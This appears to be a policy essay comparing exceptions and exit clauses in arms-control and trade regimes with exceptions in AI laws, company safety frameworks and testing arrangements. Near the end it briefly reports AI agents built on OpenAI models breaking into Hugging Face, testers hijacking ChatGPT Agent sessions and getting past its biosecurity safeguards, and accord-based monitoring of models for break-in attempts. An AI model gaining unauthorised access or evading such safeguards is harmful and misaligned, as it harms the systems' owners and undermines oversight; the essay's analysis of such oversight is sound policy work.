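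India's 2008 exemption probably also weakened objections to China's sale of reactors to Pakistan. China could point out that the United States had obtained special treatment for its own partner, although the members had consented to India's exemption and not to Pakistan's reactors. The exemption can't have caused China's dealings with Pakistan, which began long before 2008.

### CoCom's two kinds of exception

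During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris. It was founded in 1949, had no treaty, and eventually had 17 members. Exports of the most sensitive goods on its lists needed a "general exception", which any member could block. For less advanced versions of many goods, an "administrative exception" let each government issue the licence itself and report it afterwards.

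By most accounts, governments were asking for more than a thousand general exceptions a year by the late 1970s, and the committee refused very few. Like vote counts in the EU Council, the low refusal rate doesn't show how much influence the committee had, but events after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan suggest that the veto mattered. The United States announced that it would no longer agree to general exceptions for the Soviet Union, and it kept to this policy until 1989. Governments could still allow sales that they had the power to license themselves.

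Requests to CoCom for exports to China became so numerous that in 1985 the members agreed to let governments license 27 categories of goods for China themselves. This gave governments considerably more discretion, but the members had jointly set its limits by product and technical level.

In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. This was the committee's best-known failure, and it did not involve an exception. The companies had misdescribed the equipment to the licensing authorities, so the unanimity requirement did not prevent the sale.

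CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide its own export licences. Members exchange information about some of their sales and refusals, but none can veto another's export. The veto ended at the same time as the common enemy disappeared, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

### Why some exceptions grew

The whaling rules allow a much cleaner comparison because they exempt aboriginal subsistence hunting as well as research. For subsistence hunting, the IWC must first approve a number of whales by a three-quarters vote. Aboriginal hunters took 357 whales in 1986 and 365 in 2022, and never many more than 400 in any year between. Over the same period, the annual catch under research permits rose from 185 to almost 1,300 before research whaling ended.

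Demand explains part of the difference, since a village in Alaska needs a limited amount of meat, while Japan had a national market and a factory ship. Requiring prior approval can also harm groups that have no part in a dispute. In 2002, during the dispute over commercial whaling, Japan and its allies blocked the bowhead whale quota for Alaskan and Russian communities for several months.

An exception with a vague purpose is easier to stretch. Under the whaling ban, "scientific research" covered catches that nobody had thought necessary before, and under the nuclear export rules, "safe operation" came to include ordinary refuelling. A research exemption from an AI pause could be stretched in the same way. Not every member used these clauses, however. Most IWC members had no whaling fleet, and few nuclear suppliers had a reason to defy the others by supplying India or Pakistan.

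Prior approval controlled who used an exception more than how much they used it. India, for example, received an unlimited exemption. A cap on quantity, like the one on emergency use of methyl bromide, would have restrained Japan more reliably. If Article VIII had limited Japan to its pre-ban average of about 27 whales a year, Japan could have killed fewer than 900 under permit between 1987 and 2019, however it defined science.

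## Refusing inspections and leaving arms treaties on security grounds

Japan reported how many whales it killed under its research permits, and the IWC published the figures. Arms treaties, by contrast, often depend on inspectors to find out what a government is doing. If a government can keep inspectors out on security grounds, the other parties may not learn whether it is also breaking the treaty's main rule.

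### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. Inspectors from the OPCW, the convention's organisation in The Hague, routinely visit the sites that members declare. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any other place on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right under the convention to refuse.

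The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule favours inspection. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council agree within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Under the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, an inspection would instead need the votes of at least 30 of the council's 51 members.

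The convention lets an inspected state protect military secrets through "managed access". The state may cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors choose at random. It may take such measures to protect national security, but not to hide a breach, and it must try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

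Congress went further in a law it passed in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate approved the convention. Under the U.S. Code, the President may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. This covers both routine and challenge inspections, and a possible threat is enough. The President can also object to an individual inspector, and no court may review the objection. Another provision bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

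The other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention never agreed to the President's power under American law to refuse a challenge inspection, so it isn't a unilateral exception in the sense used so far. A state can't justify breaking a treaty by citing its own legislation, so a President who used this power would breach the convention.

Critics warned that other governments would copy the American provisions, and arms control specialists later reported that India and South Korea had similar powers to refuse inspections. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 requires a minister to authorise each inspection, but contains no separate power to refuse one on security grounds.

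No President appears to have used the power, and no member appears to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere since 1997. The United States has accused Russia, Iran and others of hiding chemical weapons programmes, but has raised its suspicions in private talks and public reports instead. So the share of relevant conduct that passes through the procedure, which is the first sign of practical weight, is zero for challenge inspections.

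A likely reason nobody has challenged another state is that the accuser has a lot to lose. The American law can't explain it, because states without such a law haven't been challenged either. Suppose the accuser is 70 per cent sure that a site holds weapons, but expects inspectors to find them only half the time because the accused gets several days' warning. The inspection then has a 35 per cent chance of proving the charge and a 65 per cent chance of finding nothing. More than half of the inspections that found nothing would have cleared a guilty state. The accuser might also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused could demand an inspection in return.

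The procedure may still deter cheating, since a government with a hidden arsenal can't be sure that nobody will request an inspection. But no member has requested one in almost thirty years, so the procedure probably deters less each year.

### Nuclear inspectors and national laws

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other parties from acquiring them. Each of those parties signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

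In July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The Director General replied that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement, according to an IAEA report whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The Iranian and American laws both let a government refuse inspections that it has promised by treaty, but Iran passed its law after an attack and has acted on it.

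Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but could not enter Iran's other nuclear facilities, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. As Tabnak points out, none of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 and has since asked for regular reports on the uranium, but it can't make Iran open the sites.

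An Additional Protocol with the Agency gives inspectors more information and wider access than the basic safeguards agreement does. The United States included a "national security exclusion" in its protocol, which has been in force since 2009. The exclusion covers activities "with direct national security significance" and related places and information. Protocols for states without nuclear weapons allow managed access but contain no such exclusion.

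The American exclusion probably does little damage. The United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons, so inspections there mainly show that it accepts some of the burdens it wants others to bear. The same exclusion would defeat the protocol's purpose in Iran or South Korea.

### Uranium for submarines

States without nuclear weapons have one potentially large exception to safeguards. The NPT forbids them to make nuclear explosives, but not to use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards while it is used this way.

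The state must first tell the Agency what it intends to do, confirm that it has not promised to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and undertake not to make weapons from it. It then makes an arrangement with the Agency that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. It must report the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

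The Agency must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, reporting and other procedures, and does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". A government can therefore decide alone to build nuclear submarines, but it needs the Agency's agreement on the arrangement before it takes their fuel out of safeguards. *IAEA safeguards the continuing challenge of nuclear submarines*, published by InDepthNews, calls the paragraph a "loophole" or "grey area". The worry is that a submarine can stay at sea for months, out of inspectors' reach, and that some naval reactors burn uranium pure enough for a bomb.

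No country has yet concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Canada planned nuclear submarines in the 1980s but cancelled them. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now negotiating with the IAEA.

Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. For the boats it builds itself, it expects to receive complete, welded reactor units. Australia told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that removing the fuel would be extremely difficult and would disable the submarine, and that the fuel would need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. According to the IAEA (2022), Australia has promised not to build the plants needed for that processing.

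### What the Board must approve

Paragraph 14 requires an arrangement with "the Agency", which could mean either the Director General and his staff or the 35 governments on the Board. The AUKUS countries and China disagree about which body has to decide, and when.

The AUKUS partners argue that the Director General may negotiate in confidence, as he does on other safeguards matters. When the Board approved Australia's safeguards agreement decades ago, the text already included paragraph 14 as Article 14, and the Board authorised the Director General "to conclude and subsequently implement" the agreement. IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023) adds that he will send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action".

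China wants governments to settle the meaning of Article 14 first. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that nobody has ever applied the article and that states disagree on what counts as a permitted military activity. The ministry cites a 1978 letter to Australia in which the then Director General said that the Board had had no occasion to interpret the article. In the UK government's *AUKUS partners’ statement to the IAEA Board of Governors, 15 September 2023* (2023), the AUKUS partners cite an exchange of letters between Australia and the Director General to support their own position. China Daily reported that China's envoy also said an arrangement negotiated without consensus among the member states would be invalid.

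China's argument for a decision by the Board is much better than its argument for consensus. The first country to use an exception will set a precedent for the others, and the Board can hardly supervise safeguards if it has no say in how they stop. But the safeguards agreement does not require the consent of every member state, and the Board can decide most questions by majority vote. Requiring consensus would let China block Australian submarines, and presumably let Australia's allies block those of any other country.

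"Appropriate action" could mean that the Board votes to approve or reject the arrangement, which would give it prior approval over the procedures, or that it merely takes note of what the Director General and Australia have decided. *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) dismisses suggestions that anyone would bypass the Board as "categorically false", but does not say what the AUKUS partners expect the Board to do. *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) backs the Secretariat's independent mandate to deal directly with the states concerned. It says the EU looks forward to "appropriate action" once the arrangement is final, but does not define the phrase either.

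China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in November 2021 that the Board had created an agenda item on AUKUS by consensus, but the partners said in June 2026 that the item had "never enjoyed consensus support", according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 7* (2026). Both statements might be defensible if the partners opposed the item but let the Board adopt its agenda without forcing a vote.

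Five years after the AUKUS announcement, Australia and the Agency were still discussing how to account for the material and inspect the new sites (Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026)). South Korea told the Agency in September 2026 that it also wanted an arrangement, and held its first technical talks in October. On 18 November China's ambassador told the Board that it and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the Agency already had the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

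South Korea plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. This uranium is far less useful for weapons than the highly enriched fuel in British and American naval reactors, but loose material in a fuel factory will be harder for inspectors to track than fuel sealed in a reactor. A rule the Board adopted for Australia's welded units might therefore work poorly for South Korea.

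A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. For South Korea, the Agency's agreement therefore matters considerably in practice, though mostly because an outside supplier insists on it. Iran enriches its own uranium and has no such supplier. Diario de Pernambuco reports that Iran now says it needs its stock, including the part enriched to 60 per cent, for naval propulsion. If Iran sought an arrangement under paragraph 14, governments that had defended a narrow role for the Board in Australia's case might regret the precedent.

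### The supreme interests clause

A safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a government can also end inspections by leaving the treaty. Article X lets it withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but nobody else has to accept its reasons.

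Most major arms treaties have something similar.

| Treaty | Notice | What the departing state must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | 3 months | Nothing in the notice |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | The extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The extraordinary events |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | 6 months | The extraordinary events |
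| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | The extraordinary events |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 6 months, or until the end of a war if later | Its reasons, with no supreme interests test |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | The extraordinary events |

An arms treaty without an exit clause might be very hard to leave lawfully. Helfer recounts that when the UN's lawyers were drafting the law of treaties in 1963, one of them proposed that disarmament treaties without such a clause should continue indefinitely. Governments adopted a vaguer rule instead. Helfer adds that a state remains bound if its attempt to leave ignores the treaty's conditions.

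### What the others did with the notice

North Korea cited security first to refuse inspectors and then to announce its withdrawal from the NPT. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal, citing the Agency's demand and American military exercises with South Korea. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. American diplomats opened talks, and on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it.

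North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT at once, claiming that only one day remained of the notice it gave in 1993. Even if the other parties had insisted on a new three-month notice period, it would have ended on 10 April. The Security Council met on 9 April and took no action. It did not demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The NPT's members, however, have avoided a formal decision on North Korea's status.

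On 13 December 2001, the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty largely prohibited the defences it wanted to build against missiles from smaller states. President Putin called the decision a mistake but not a threat to Russian security. During the six-month notice period, the two governments negotiated a short treaty cutting deployed warheads, which they signed in May 2002. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

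The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 2 February 2019, the United States gave notice of withdrawal, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, but said it would stay in the treaty if Russia destroyed the missile. Russia denied the charge and suspended its own obligations. The other NATO members supported the United States. Nobody changed position during the six-month notice period. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

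New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its protocol let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection in exceptional cases. In August 2022 Russia applied this exemption to all its facilities, complaining that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 it suspended the whole treaty, skipping the notice period for withdrawal, although the text did not provide for suspension. The United States called the move legally invalid and stopped sending Russia data and notifications. Russia promised to stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer check this properly. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no signed replacement.

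A smaller exception, the refusal of inspectors, therefore came before the suspension of the treaty, as it had in North Korea in 1993. In both cases the refusal gave the other side weeks or months of warning that the treaty was at risk, which may be more useful than a formal notice.

The recent departures from the landmine convention followed the rules more closely. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, all citing the danger from Russia, which had never joined. Other parties and the UN Secretary-General expressed regret and urged them to reconsider, but offered nothing that would have made a Russian invasion less likely. All five had left by late February 2026. Ukraine could not leave during a war, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the convention. Several parties objected that the convention doesn't allow suspension.

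Of these departures, only North Korea's first attempt was reversed during the notice period. North Korea wanted direct talks, which the United States could offer. In the other cases, the departing states' partners could not or would not meet their objections. This record somewhat understates the value of notice, because a government that has publicly announced its departure has already made up its mind, and the record omits states that privately threatened to leave and then accepted a deal.

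Three months' notice may also be too short for a treaty on nuclear weapons. Before the 2025 attacks, analysts estimated that Iran could further enrich enough of its 60 per cent uranium for a first bomb within weeks. If Iran had given notice of leaving the NPT then, it could have had the uranium ready before the notice expired. Weapons work during the notice period would still break the treaty, and the Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. But the Council would have to agree on a response, and any permanent member could veto it.

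### Would great powers have joined without an exit?

Defenders of these clauses reply that the strongest states would never have accepted the treaties without them. The ratification debates provide some support. In the 1963 test ban talks, American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause because they expected the Senate to demand one, partly in case China tested a bomb. Soviet negotiators thought the clause unnecessary because they believed a sovereign state could always leave a treaty that harmed it. The clause was therefore arguably necessary for American acceptance but not for Soviet acceptance.

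The chemical weapons debate of 1997 is better evidence, because the convention's withdrawal clause may have decided a vote. Many Republican senators feared that the convention would help hostile states obtain chemical technology. On the day of the vote, President Clinton promised in a letter to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw if that happened. Lott then announced his support, and the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. Approval required 67 votes, so it would have failed if eight of the 29 Republicans who voted in favour had voted against. We can't know how many of them the letter persuaded, but Clinton could not have made the promise credibly without a withdrawal clause.

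That argument does not cover the presidential power to refuse inspections. Congress enacted that power well over a year after the United States joined the convention, so it can't have been a condition of joining. When the Senate approved the convention, it attached 28 conditions, including the ban on sending samples abroad, and could have insisted on a right to refuse inspections.

A withdrawal clause doesn't always persuade doubters. In 1999 Clinton told senators that he was ready to use the supreme interests clause of the nuclear test ban treaty if the American arsenal could no longer be kept reliable without testing. The Senate still rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Finke cites the UN Charter as an example of a prominent treaty that great powers joined without an exit clause. However, the five permanent members of the Security Council had vetoes, so they had less need for such a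 clause.

Supporters of a treaty have reason to exaggerate how much its exit clause matters when trying to win over sceptics. The landmine negotiations offered a practical test of its importance. In September 1997 the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay before some of the rules applied, and a right to withdraw during a war if its supreme interests required it. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. More than 160 states eventually joined the treaty.

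The refusal therefore probably kept a great power out of the convention, although withdrawal was only one of several American demands. That may have been acceptable for landmines, since each country that stops laying them saves lives whether or not the United States takes part. A ban on nuclear tests or a limit on missiles depends much more on the largest powers, so its negotiators would find it harder to refuse them a right to withdraw. They could still ask for a longer notice period. Senators in the 1963 and 1997 debates wanted assurance that the United States could leave, and a clause requiring twelve months' notice would also have given them that.

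## Exceptions in AI rules, company commitments and testing arrangements now in force

The main AI laws exclude national security from the start, so a government that uses AI for that purpose usually doesn't have to notify anyone. By contrast, a government that leaves an arms treaty has to give notice, and inspectors know when a government turns them away.

### Security and defence in AI law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are not members, helped negotiate it.

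Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Each party can therefore choose whether to apply the convention to those activities. National defence falls outside the convention altogether, so the defence clause is a scope limitation in Bartels and Paddeu's terms.

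Because the security clause lacks the words "it considers", an outside judge following the International Court of Justice's reasoning about the Nicaragua embargo could decide whether a system really served national security. But the convention gives no court that task. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and they meet in a conference that can make recommendations on interpretation. They must report to the conference on how they apply the convention, but they do not appear to have a duty to list the activities they have left out.

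There is a collective procedure, but it has few powers that an exception could weaken. The European Court of Human Rights is a stronger check on the Council of Europe's own members. It can hear a complaint about state surveillance whether or not the AI convention covers the software.

During the talks, human rights groups opposed a blanket exclusion for security. At the signing, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had contributed to the drafting, told Reuters that the security exemption and the lighter scrutiny of companies were disappointing. The explanatory report published with the convention narrows the exclusion somewhat by keeping ordinary police work covered unless national security is at stake.

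Negotiators argued even harder about whether the convention should cover companies. The United States and several other non-members wanted it to bind only public bodies. Under the compromise, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to private firms or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". The insurance hypothesis fits this bargain fairly well, since the United States signed on the first day, but nobody knows whether it would have refused a text with a narrower security clause.

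The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds 27 states and has much stronger enforcement. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also leaves the member states' powers over national security unchanged.

The word "exclusively" limits the exception. For example, the Act does not apply to software that a company builds for an army to pick out vehicles in drone footage. If a police force later uses the same software to search a crowd, the Act applies, and the preamble makes the police force responsible for compliance.

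The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. National governments also excluded defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022, but the European Parliament's position of June 2023 did not exclude national security. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, later reported from internal documents that France had pressed especially hard for the exclusion. The governments argued that the EU treaty leaves national security solely to each member.

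Critics replied with a 2020 judgment on telephone and internet data, *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security. The judgment helps them less than it may seem, because the governments in that case were trying to avoid a law that applied to them, whereas the AI Act itself limits where it applies. The judgment does suggest that the Court would check whether a purpose was exclusively national security, but people are unlikely to bring a case if they don't know that an intelligence service has used AI on their files.

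The Act also contains an exception with a real review procedure. Article 46 allows a national authority to permit a high-risk system before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. The permission stands if nobody objects within 15 days. If a government objects, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified, and the authority must withdraw it if it was not.

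Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, governments will therefore have an incentive to choose the label that brings less scrutiny. An interior ministry that describes its purpose as public security will face review by 26 other governments and the Commission, but it will avoid that review if it can plausibly call the same purpose national security. The number of permissions under Article 46 could then stay low while the use of unchecked systems grows, as happened with GATT's safeguards clause.

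The Act also exempts scientific research, but with a clearer boundary than the whaling convention's. The exemption covers models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for research, along with tests before a product goes on sale. The Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions. An outsider can more easily check whether a company has put a product on the market than whether a government's motives are scientific.

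### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite its framework without asking the others. The companies made these promises in parallel, with no vote or council behind them, so a competitor clause can weaken the promises but has no collective procedure to weaken.

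| Framework | What another developer must do, or fail to do | Conditions for relaxing or continuing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Develop or release a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
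| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Be close enough that Anthropic lacks a significant lead | No test comparable to OpenAI's, though Anthropic publishes risk reports and safety plans |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | None stated |

OpenAI's leaders decide with advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule them. Google DeepMind uses the loosest wording, saying that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

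Anthropic made the largest change. An earlier version of its policy already said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 went further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

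Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. This is a serious argument if the danger is a weakest-link problem, in which one company's restraint does not prevent a catastrophe that another company's model causes. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that the change showed how poorly prepared society was for the risks. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

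A further objection is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose a reckless developer creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and four careful ones add almost nothing. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards and adds an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, and the developer can say with some justification that it has made little difference. If all four reason this way, each may judge its own increase accurately without anyone assessing the combined effect, which is to raise the total to 13.5 per cent, about a third more than the original risk.

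OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits the damage but doesn't remove it, because one very careless developer could still release all the others from most of their obligations. Applying the clause also requires knowing what safeguards a rival has, which companies keep partly secret for good reasons. A developer under commercial pressure may be too quick to assume that its competitors' safeguards are weak.

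No developer appears to have announced relaxing a safeguard under one of these clauses. This is modest evidence that OpenAI hasn't relaxed one, since its clause requires an announcement. Anthropic did not need to invoke its old clause, because it could change the policy. Amending a policy gives a company a broader way out of its commitments than any competitor clause does, and doesn't require meeting the four conditions in OpenAI's clause. Amendments can also tighten a policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a revision after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

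Laws now enforce some of these promises. Since January 2026 a California statute has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. The exceptions are part of the framework, so a company that properly used its competitor clause would presumably be complying. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, undertake to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. The Commission can demand information about that judgment and, under the AI Act, can ultimately restrict a model or order its recall. A competitor clause could therefore weaken this review if the Commission treated a rival's conduct as a reason to accept more risk.

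### Who controls joint testing

Ten members launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

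The network's joint exercises have mainly compared testing methods. The first, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1. For the second, in early 2025, institutes tested a Mistral model and a Google model in ten languages. Anyone could download these models, so the institutes could choose them without a developer's consent. A third exercise in 2025 examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for risks such as fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The network has no power to approve or block a model, and a member that disliked a planned test could stay out.

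Tests of unreleased models depend on separate agreements between an institute and a developer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has made similar arrangements. The developer decides which version to provide and how long the testers have with it, although an institute can ask for more. The British institute says that it is not a regulator, that it keeps some findings confidential for security or commercial reasons, and that developers make the release decisions.

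A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the arrangement obliges companies to do little. According to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), Google gave the British institute access only after releasing the model to the public in March 2025. The lawmakers thought this broke the Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it had kept them. No body had the authority to decide who was right, and the model stayed on sale.

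Yet test results can change what a developer does. In 2025 American government testers found that an attacker could combine two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to take over a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers also found ways around the product's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed those safeguards. These repairs cost little and protected OpenAI's own customers. They don't show that a company would act on a finding if that meant delaying a product by six months.

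The testers may also lack the funding to make such a finding. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the American testing centre, now called CAISSI, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They cite a count of 59 notable American models released last year. If CAISSI had to test them all, it could spend about $250,000 on each.

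### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, sets out four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

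None of the four commitments requires a company to delay a release, so the companies had little need for an exception. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, so a company can choose its own auditor and methods. An auditor that finds a failure reports it to the company's board. Lee and Hedlin add that the Accord requires no report to a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines.

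The signatories agreed to meet and establish common standards. This could grow into a collective procedure, but the published commitments don't specify how the companies would decide or whether a standard would bind a company that disagreed. The Accord also says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress did so, the wording of any security or competitor exception would begin to matter, because the companies would then have a legal duty that an exception could excuse them from.

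Supporters can fairly answer that outside audits are better than companies checking only themselves, and that six rivals agreed to them within weeks of a serious incident. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. That will depend partly on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of break-ins and other AI incidents. Without such reports, Washington may not know enough to warn another government. Lee and Hedlin note that the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

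### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States held their first dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, both governments announced further exchanges and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, except that the next exchange is due "by November" in the American statement and "in November" in the Chinese one, and only the American statement uses the term "super intelligence".

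An agreement to exchange views involves no common decision from which a government might need an exemption. The U.S.-China channel could eventually create a duty to warn, but its terms are not settled. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would give. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of mid-November the public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

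Specialists suggested to VOA two thresholds that would produce quite different channels. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Until the governments agree on a threshold, each can decide for itself that an incident was not serious enough to mention.

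Even a government that wanted to warn the other might learn of an incident too late. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin observe that no American federal law specifically requires such reports. China has broad authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised testing body like CAISI.

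On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing methods would be useful, but it is much less than joint testing, because neither government would have to show the other a model or accept the other's findings.

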